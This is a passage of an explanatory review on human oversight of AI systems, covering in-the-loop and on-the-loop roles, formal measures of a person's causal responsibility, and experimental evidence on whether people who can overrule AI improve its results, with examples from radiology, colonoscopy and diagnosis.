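The regulation holds the driver responsible in both cases, so her role responsibility stays the same when she changes from a gate to a switch, although a moment's inattention has a different result. The 2024 text left its specific rules for system-initiated lane changes blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN forum in charge later voted to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres because readers might misinterpret them. In 2026 a UN working group adopted new draft amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative had reservations, thinking the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

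### Which decision?

The car's driver is a gate for one decision and a switch for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop. Whether a human is in the loop depends on where one decision process ends and the next begins.

The same is true of the radiologist. She is a gate for the report if it can't go out without her signature, but she has no part in which spots the detector marks on a given scan. If the software also sorts the waiting scans by urgency and she can reorder the list, she is a switch for the order in which patients are diagnosed. The hospital could truthfully advertise that a doctor approves every report, even if most of the harm came from urgent scans that the software put at the bottom of the list.

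*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. A user who approves the overall plan cannot catch a mistake in one step, and an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Both have some control over what the agent does, but possibly not over the decision that causes the harm.

Taken literally, Baum and Laux's definition of a gate implies that if either of two radiologists can sign a report, neither is in the loop, because neither is necessary. The simplest fix is to apply the definition to the role instead of the individual. The hospital then has a gate, but it still needs to record who signed each report.

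### Independent and dependent judgement

Because people in the same causal position can think in very different ways, Baum and Laux also classify how a person forms her judgement. She may form it independently of the system, which they call complementary intelligence, or through the system's representations, which they call hybrid intelligence. The test is whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. Either kind of judgement can occur in either causal position, which gives four combinations.

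| | Independent judgement | System-dependent judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge sees a defendant's risk score but decides the sentence using her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. | A surgeon operates through a display that overlays scans and AI tissue labels on the patient's body. |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when his own assessment calls for it. | An intensive-care clinician can override an AI warning system, but long use of it has shaped what she sees as dangerous. |

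The intensive-care case is the most worrying. The system issues its alerts without the clinician, and she contributes by noticing when it is wrong. If it regularly misses one pattern of deterioration, she may have learned to overlook that pattern too. She would still have the authority to override the system, but could no longer judge independently when she should.

Baum and Laux accept that dependence comes in degrees. Their test is also lenient, because it depends on what a person could have done. Their example of independent judgement is breast-screening radiologists who work with AI marks. The radiologist in the aneurysm case also passes the test, since she would have reported the scan as normal without the mark, but she still followed the mark. A useful check requires the ability to judge independently, but having that ability does not mean she used it in this case.

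### What makes someone an overseer?

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary in order to substantially reduce the risks that AI creates. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. On their account, an overseer is always on the loop, since overseeing a process does not require taking part in every decision.

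A radiologist who signs every draft report without reading it is in the loop, because no report goes out without her signature, but she oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think this distinction matters for EU law, which seems to require human approval in one place and a capable overseer in another.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The radiologist has causal power, but she may lack knowledge because she has no time to learn anything about each case, or self-control because the work is too dull for anyone to keep their mind on it. Other people have the knowledge but lack causal power because they have only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an employer who ignores their reports.

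Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility. If so, a radiologist who has the time and knowledge to check her reports but does not care is morally responsible for them without being an effective overseer. A colleague who signs her reports in the same way but has no time to check them may be neither morally responsible nor an effective overseer.

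The opposite case is a supervisor who does the job well and never acts. Suppose he can cancel reports, watches 200 of them go out overnight and rightly cancels none. He would be a gate if the hospital required his endorsement, but it does not, so Baum and Laux conclude that he made no causal difference to any of the reports. He did change what would have happened if one had been wrong. Tracking depends on the same kind of counterfactual, and much of good oversight consists of being ready to intervene.

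This makes oversight hard to verify, because a supervisor who slept all night would leave the same record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which no one can measure from a single quiet night. A hospital could learn more by planting a few known errors among harmless test cases and counting how many the supervisor catches.

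If a supervisor cancels a report, he becomes necessary for that outcome. A supervisor who intervenes often can therefore look like a gatekeeper, but he is still on the loop because other reports go out without him.

### Operating and overseeing at once

One person often has both jobs. The car's driver acts as a gate when she sets the destination and as a switch when she supervises the driving. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who both uses and oversees a diagnostic system, overriding its mistakes and reporting patterns of error to others.

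The two roles conflict because someone who helps to produce a decision is poorly placed to judge it from outside, and automation bias may already have affected her view. If the radiologist made a mistake by trusting a mark, she may only repeat it when she checks her own report. She may also have an interest in not finding errors if her department rewards her for speed.

Taking her out of the process would not solve the problem. A person who only watches must stay alert without the engagement and familiarity that come from doing the work. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation can make the remaining human task harder while giving people less practice at it. Often there is also nobody else who could do the overseeing.

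Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. One is to spread oversight across several layers, so that someone independent can catch what the operator misses. In Gaube and colleagues' version, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for gradual changes in the AI's performance. A governance committee can then restrict the software to certain patients. These later checks protect future patients more than the current one. Adding layers can also blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers.

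The other remedy is to design the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. For example, a hospital could show the radiologist where her reports differ from those of a colleague who read the same scans without AI. That seems more promising than telling her to be careful because, as *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out, a system's design and the context of its use contribute to automation bias. Baum and Laux do not claim that either remedy removes the conflict. The benchmark must also actually be independent, since a second detector trained on the same scans might mark the same healthy artery.

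## How can a person's causal share in an outcome be measured?

An inquiry into the patient's stroke would examine how much the radiologist's report contributed to that one outcome, while a hospital deciding whether she should keep checking the software would need to estimate how much her checks will change the next few thousand outcomes. Researchers have built different measures for these two purposes, and the same person can score 1 on one measure and almost 0 on the other.

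Intuition is an unreliable guide to causal shares because it depends on who is acting. One experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a story about making money by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the human more causal and more blameworthy than the AI for an equal contribution. There may be good moral reasons to treat people and machines differently, but a measure of causation should score equal contributions equally.

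### Degrees of responsibility

Measures for past outcomes often start from a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. Let L, M and F each equal 1 if the lightning, the match or the fire, respectively, occurs, and 0 if it does not. Then F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that it burns only when both lightning and a match occur, the equation becomes F = min(L, M). To work out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for M with M = 0 and solves the model again with the other equations unchanged.

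Suppose a hospital orders a catheter procedure if either of two doctors signs for it, and both sign. An obvious test of whether doctor A caused the procedure is to ask whether it would have gone ahead without her signature. It would have, because doctor B signed too. The same is true of B, so by this test neither doctor caused the procedure, even though nobody else authorised it.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid this result by also testing an act in changed circumstances. Roughly, A's signature is a cause because it would have been decisive if B had not signed. Chockler and Halpern quantify this idea in *Responsibility and Blame*. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change to make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

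Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so those voters each score 1. In the hospital, A's signature would have been decisive if B had not signed, and vice versa. That is one change, so each doctor scores 1/2. If the hospital required both signatures, each doctor could have stopped the procedure alone and would score 1. A second signature therefore reduces a doctor's degree of responsibility only if the hospital could act on either signature alone.

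These scores don't add up to a fixed total. The six winning voters in the close election have a combined score of 6, while the eleven in the unanimous one have a combined score of almost 2. A voter whose candidate wins 100–99 gets the same score as someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election, though the first voter might reasonably feel that others share responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that American tort law often lets an injured person recover the whole loss from either of two wrongdoers, so a doctor with a score of 1/2 might still have to pay all the damages.

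The score also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock shatters it just before the second arrives. A model that records only who threw gives each thrower 1/2, but one that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives the second thrower 0. Halpern considers this an advantage because it focuses debate on which model describes the world better. But if an inquiry's model has no variable for the detector's threshold, the inquiry cannot find that the threshold was a cause.

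Traffic researchers face the two-doctors problem whenever several road users block someone's path. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, score each road user by the proportion of another's possible moves that they take away. If a pedestrian has ten possible moves when a robot stands still but only eight when it drives past, the robot scores 0.2. In one simulated crossing, a robot and a pedestrian blocked the same two moves of a third party. Each scored 0 individually, because the other would have blocked those moves anyway. George and colleagues therefore also score groups, which gives the pair a positive score. They then rank the group's members, placing those who already restrict the third party above anyone whose movement matters only in combination with theirs.

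### Degrees of blame

A person's signature can be decisive in causing a harm that they had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

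Suppose the radiologist thought there was a 5% chance that the mark on the scan was false. The procedure required her report, so her degree of blame for sending a patient with a healthy artery to undergo it is 0.05. Now suppose the hospital had circulated figures showing that 40% of such marks are false, and she never read them. Her degree of blame is 0.40 if it is based on what she should have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs but does not determine which one to use. That choice raises the dispute over culpable ignorance between Michael Zimmerman and his critics.

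Degree of blame is also narrower than moral blame, since it leaves out the person's intentions and what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern give the example of President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering his alternatives and their likely results.

### Was the decision reasonable?

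In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* to ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be correct.

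Two proposed measures apply to a single decision in which a person made the final choice. The first is the person's share in the information behind the decision. Calculating it requires working out what someone should conclude from the software alone, from their own observation alone and from both together. The closer the combined conclusion is to the one from their own observation, the larger the person's share. The second measure is how reasonable the choice was, given the combined conclusion and the value of each possible result. The best available choice scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

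Douer and Meyer's worked example fits the radiologist if its "signals" stand for aneurysms. One patient in five has an aneurysm, and the software reports one on this scan. The probability of an aneurysm is 72% based on the software alone, 1% based only on what she sees, and 8% based on both. Her share in the information is 79%, even though the software is generally the better detector. With the payoffs they assume, dismissing the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it has an expected value of −8.4, so dismissing it scores 1 for reasonableness. If the alarm then turns out to be correct, she was wrong and supplied most of the information behind the error, but she made the best choice given the information she had.

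Separating the information share from the reasonableness score is useful because investigators who know the outcome can easily mistake bad luck for bad judgement. However, the information share describes how an ideal reasoner would have combined the evidence, which may not be how the person did it. The reasonableness score also depends on the units of the payoffs. A choice worth 1 point less than the best one scores 0.37. Multiplying every payoff by ten changes nothing about the case, but it lowers the score for the same choice to less than 0.0001.

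### Comparing a team with a person working alone

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use structural causal models to compare ways of making decisions. They score a policy's blameworthiness by how much it increases the probability of harm compared with a reference policy. If doctors would err in 5% of cases working alone and 8% using software, the blameworthiness score for introducing the software is 0.03. If the software reduces errors, the score is 0. They also lower the score when the new policy saves money or time.

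One way to assign responsibility for a particular error is to ask whether a person working alone would have made it too. This has been studied in systems where software decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. Under this approach, an error is avoidable if the person alone would have been right, and the AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism are responsible for it. If the person would also have been wrong, the error is inevitable. The person is then responsible if the software flagged the case, and the AI and the designers are responsible if it did not.

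Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the doctor. Of the system's 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable. The system had flagged only 2 of the inevitable errors, so the stand-in doctor was responsible for 2 of the 158.

Responsibility for the other 83 inevitable errors is harder to assign. Flagging these cases would have changed nothing, because the stand-in doctor would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues accept this but still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because they think a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That is a sensible duty to place on designers, but it is a role responsibility, and failing to meet it did not cause these errors.

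The scheme also does not account for software that misleads the person who reviews its output. Without the software's mark, the radiologist would have reported the scan as normal, so her error counts as avoidable. The scheme therefore clears her of all responsibility, although she had the scan in front of her and wrote the report herself.

### An average share

The formula 1/(N + 1) applies to known acts with a known outcome. Douer and Meyer built their ResQu model to measure the average share over future cases, which matters more to a designer. The model is based on entropy, a concept from information theory.

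Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about something before observing it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy of a toss is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. If the coin has two heads, the entropy is 0. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

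In the general model, a person's causal share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once one knows everything the machine has observed, concluded and recommended, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. The model contains no other source of randomness, so it attributes whatever remains to the person. For the radiologist this becomes simpler. She has the last word, so the final action is her decision, X. The software affects her only through its output, Y. Her share is therefore

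Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about her decision once one has seen the software's output. If the output always settles what she will report, her share is 0. If it gives no clue, her share is 1.

A hospital can calculate this from its records by using the joint entropy H(X,Y), the uncertainty about both decisions taken as a pair:

Resp = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X).

Suppose the software flags half of all scans, and the radiologist overrules it on 1% of the flagged scans and 1% of the others. She then reports an aneurysm on half of all scans too, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of flag and report have frequencies of 49.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 49.5%, which gives a joint entropy of 1.08 bits. Her share is (1.08 − 1)/1, or 0.08. If she overrules the software on 10% of each group instead, her share is 0.47.

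Her share also depends on how often the software flags a scan. Suppose it flags only 2% of scans, and she again overrules it on 1% of flagged scans and 1% of unflagged ones. Her share is now 0.42 instead of 0.08, because about a third of the aneurysms she reports are ones the software did not flag. Two hospitals with the same rate of overruling can therefore have very different causal shares.

The calculation assumes that these frequencies are stable and can be estimated from a long enough record. If the radiologist is still learning how the software behaves, or becomes less careful as she tires, a single figure for the whole period may be misleading. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the figure at different times to see whether it stabilizes.

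### What the model predicts

To predict a person's causal share before anyone has used a system, Douer and Meyer treat the person and the machine as two detectors that pick up different, imperfect clues. They apply this to a weapon that must distinguish targets from similar-looking objects. A detector's sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average reading for targets and its average reading for everything else. They assume that the person knows how good the machine is, combines its output with her own observation as well as possible, and considers each kind of error as serious as the machine's designers do.

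Under these assumptions, the person's share falls as the machine becomes more sensitive and rises as she becomes more sensitive. Her calculated share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% when both have high sensitivity and 60–80% when both have low sensitivity, since a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

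A user's causal share can rise when she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each type of error is. If their thresholds for calling something a target are very different, a rational user should rely less on the machine, even if it is three times as sensitive as she is. Her share then rises from less than 10% to 40–50%. For example, if a detector's maker considers missed aneurysms much worse than unnecessary procedures, a radiologist who disagrees should rely on it less.

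In the model, a person in the loop and a person on the loop have the same causal share if both weigh the same information and make the final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction is less substantial than people often think. But the result holds only because the model does not include time, which amounts to assuming that the person on the loop always decides before the weapon fires.

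### Two experiments

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. (A misprint in the paper's expanded formula subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y).) In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether it was a good or defective item. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a classification system's conclusion. Participants gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

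Half of the students did a hard version of the task, in which good and defective items were similar in length, and the other half did an easier version. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
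| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when weak judges used the strong system. They should have followed it almost every time, but they took nearly four times the predicted share. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the system, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by always following it. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their ability. A hospital that set a minimum causal share for its staff could make its diagnoses worse in the same way.

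The second experiment gave 30 students the hard version and two equally sensitive systems. One balanced the two kinds of error in line with the students' payoffs. The other missed almost no defective items but wrongly rejected 65% of good ones. The model correctly predicted that students would rely much less on this second system. Their share was 85% with it, against a predicted 73%, and 43% with the balanced system, against a predicted 12%. The result for the balanced system closely matches that of the first experiment.

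Over both experiments, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98, but there were only six averages, and in five of them the students took a larger share than predicted. Some of the excess may be noise, because a student who judges similar rectangles inconsistently is harder to predict from the system's output, and the formula counts this inconsistency as a human contribution. Most of the students also came from the engineering faculty, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas radiologists rarely get such quick feedback.

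The students' impressions of how much they contributed followed the measured shares closely. But these impressions depended mainly on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had actually contributed. Someone who wrongly thinks a system is poor might therefore overestimate her own part in its results.

### What the entropy measure misses

A radiologist who ignored the scans and tossed a coin for each patient would have a causal share of 1, because the software's output would not reduce the uncertainty about her reports. In one sense this is right, since her coin would decide what happened to the patients, but it shows that a high share is no evidence of good judgement. Douer and Meyer propose using the measure to assess how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. Even if that premise is true, causal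 responsibility is not enough to make control meaningful.

The entropy measure counts only what a person adds to the uncertainty about the outcome, and someone who follows a fixed rule adds nothing. A radiologist who always reported the opposite of what the software concluded would therefore score 0, because anyone who saw the software's output could predict her report. But if the hospital removed her and acted on the software's output, every result would change, so her degree of responsibility for each result would be 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

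Many supervisors rightly leave a good system alone. A vigilant supervisor who has had no reason to intervene gets a causal share of 0, the same as one who slept through the shift. A longer record that includes rare interventions raises the share only slightly. If the software flags half of all scans and a radiologist reverses one result in a thousand, equally often in each direction, his share is 0.01. The formula includes probabilities but not the severity of outcomes, so a correction that prevents a death counts no more than a trivial one.

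The share can also be well below 1 when the machine has no influence on the person. Suppose half of the patients have aneurysms, the software classifies 95% of patients correctly, and so does a radiologist who never looks at its output. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of patients because both are usually right. Her share is 0.45, the same as if she had read all of the software's results and overruled 9.5% of the positive ones and 9.5% of the negative ones.

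Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure her unique contribution, and that she adds little where the software would have given the same answer. That reply works if the hospital wants to know whether it needs her, but not if it wants to know whether she thinks for herself.

The entropy measure therefore shows how poorly the machine's output predicts a person's decisions. It does not show whether her decisions are good, whether the machine influenced them or whether she would step in when it mattered. To measure the machine's influence, the hospital would have to intervene, as one does in a structural causal model. For example, it could give her old scans with known diagnoses and show the software's marks on only a random half. If she disagrees with the software much less often when she can see its marks, they are influencing her, and comparing her decisions with the diagnoses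 will show whether that influence helps.

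## Do people given control over AI systems use it well?

A radiologist who can overrule an aneurysm detector improves on it only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the detector classifies 95 of 100 vessels correctly. If she corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its correct answers, the final total is 94 correct, one fewer than the software alone.

More generally, let A be the share of cases that the software gets right, C the share of its errors that the person corrects, and S the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Together they are right in A(1 − S) + (1 − A)C of cases. This is more than A only if

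C/S > A/(1 − A).

If the software is right 60% of the time, a person who can override it improves the results as long as she is more than 1.5 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct output. If it is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. A person whose ability to spot errors stays the same may therefore improve the results of this year's software but worsen those of a more accurate version next year.

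The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed aneurysm does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a radiologist could lower the hospital's accuracy and still protect its patients. Most experiments measure accuracy or a similar average, so they are weaker evidence about rare disasters, which are often the reason for having a person there.

### Evidence from before language models

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants where operators take over when the automation fails. She also thought that even a motivated person could watch a display effectively for no more than about half an hour if little happened on it. One of her ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly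 ever intervene.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants awaiting trial would miss court or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm, although they could have matched it by copying the score. They were also poor at judging the accuracy of both its predictions and their own. Seeing the scores led them to make higher risk predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were laypeople with no real defendant in front of them, so judges may behave differently, but judges who see a score could also depart from it and predict less accurately than the algorithm.

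*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people working alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, or roughly 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is directly relevant to the power to overrule AI.

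The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI did the task better alone mattered even more. People and AI together beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

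In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people made an AI's answers less accurate on one task and more accurate on another. The experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%, so people must have spoiled four more of the AI's answers per 100 reviews than they corrected. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust themselves.

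These averages make the combinations look somewhat worse than they should. The analysis compares them with whichever of the two did better alone, which a hospital might not know in advance. Choosing the better one after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its performance, because its higher score may be partly due to luck.

### Evidence from language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

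The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes because few of the experiments measured how the AI performed alone. The other experiments cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the result closely resembles the one the researchers reached by hand two years earlier.

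Experiments have found doctors both too reluctant and too willing to accept a language model's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those with only conventional resources, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

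The opposite failure appears in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases each, along with ChatGPT's advice, which the doctors were free to reject. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the rest.

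In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test, in which each case begins with a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. The physician or AI system asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. Software called the gatekeeper supplies the information from the full case report and invents a realistic test result if the report contains none. A separate judge scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

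Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, described the system as four times as accurate as experienced physicians. By the published figures, it was 3.8 times as accurate as physicians without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as those with them.

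The physicians and the system worked separately, so these scores do not show how accurate a physician would be if she could overrule MAI-DxO. To avoid lowering its accuracy on the complex cases, she would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a correct one. The 2024 meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that, since human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was much stronger than the human.

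The study tested physicians individually on simulated cases, though, whereas doctors in a hospital can examine the patient and consult specialists. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

Researchers have already made such a comparison on real cases at that hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they tested an OpenAI model on patients the emergency department had already treated, grading its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Across the study's experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The use of real cases makes it harder to dismiss the AI's advantage as a product of artificial ones, but the study again compared doctors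 and AI working separately.

### Do people know when they are right?

To overrule a system well, a person needs some idea of when her judgement is better than the system's. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), participants used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. If the same holds in hospitals, a radiologist using AI could make better diagnoses while becoming worse at telling which ones to question.

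Using AI does not always make people overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. Those who had worked with an AI assistant underestimated their scores by about 0.5 points on average, and those who had worked without one by about 0.9 points. The differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at telling which of their answers were right. These results may differ from those of Fernandes and colleagues partly because participants predicted a test score rather than judging work they had just completed with AI.

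### Five causes of failure

When a report repeats a software error, a hospital cannot tell why from the report on file. But the remedy depends on the cause. More training, for example, does not help someone who saw the error but had no power to correct it.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. The clearest sign is that the person does better without the output. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment showed this sign, dismissing harmless bulges far more often when the software had not falsely marked them.

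People can accept responsibility for a system and still not watch it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. They generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take control if something went wrong. Telling supervisors that they are responsible may therefore do little to keep them alert.

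**Loss of skill** would make people perform worse without the software than they did before they started using it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Software can mark possible growths on the screen, but the doctor must still find the ones it misses.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31% lower. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the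 mix of patients or a seasonal effect might explain part of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared after adjustment for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Three of these seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence of how they fared individually.

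The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a change in the odds of detection between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. The Polish results are compatible with a fall of 11% to 47%. A moderate loss of skill that lowered the odds by 11% to 24% would fit both, although the studies counted different growths. The Polish doctors had also started using AI in routine practice, while the Norwegians had stopped using it for the last phase. Doctors who expect the software's marks on most days may search less carefully on days without them, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability.

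AI might even help to build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry about software that people use every day, but the evidence so far does not show how common or how large it is.

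**Time pressure** can stop even a skilled and sceptical person from catching errors. Bainbridge noticed that organisations often install a computer because it can decide faster or weigh more factors than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions as they happen. She doesn't have time to work out each decision herself, so at best she can judge whether it looks acceptable. A hospital could test whether time is the problem by giving radiologists twice as long for a sample of scans and counting how many more errors they catch.

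**A lack of independent information** makes extra time much less useful. A radiologist who looks only at the same pixels as the software can contribute little when the software reads them better. In the hotel-review task, people had no obvious source of knowledge that the AI lacked. By contrast, the physicians in Microsoft's study did much better with reference works, so a lack of information had held them back. If the software does not use the patient's history and earlier scans, a hospital might get more from its radiologist by giving her those than by urging her to concentrate.

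**A lack of authority** means the person recognises the error but cannot correct it, or would suffer for doing so. Experiments rarely reproduce this, because participants can usually choose any answer without justifying it to an employer. Experimental results may therefore overstate how often people in real jobs would act on their doubts. But authority alone does not produce good decisions. The students who classified rectangles had the final say, but those who were weak at the task overruled a strong system too often.

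### Which remedies have researchers tested?

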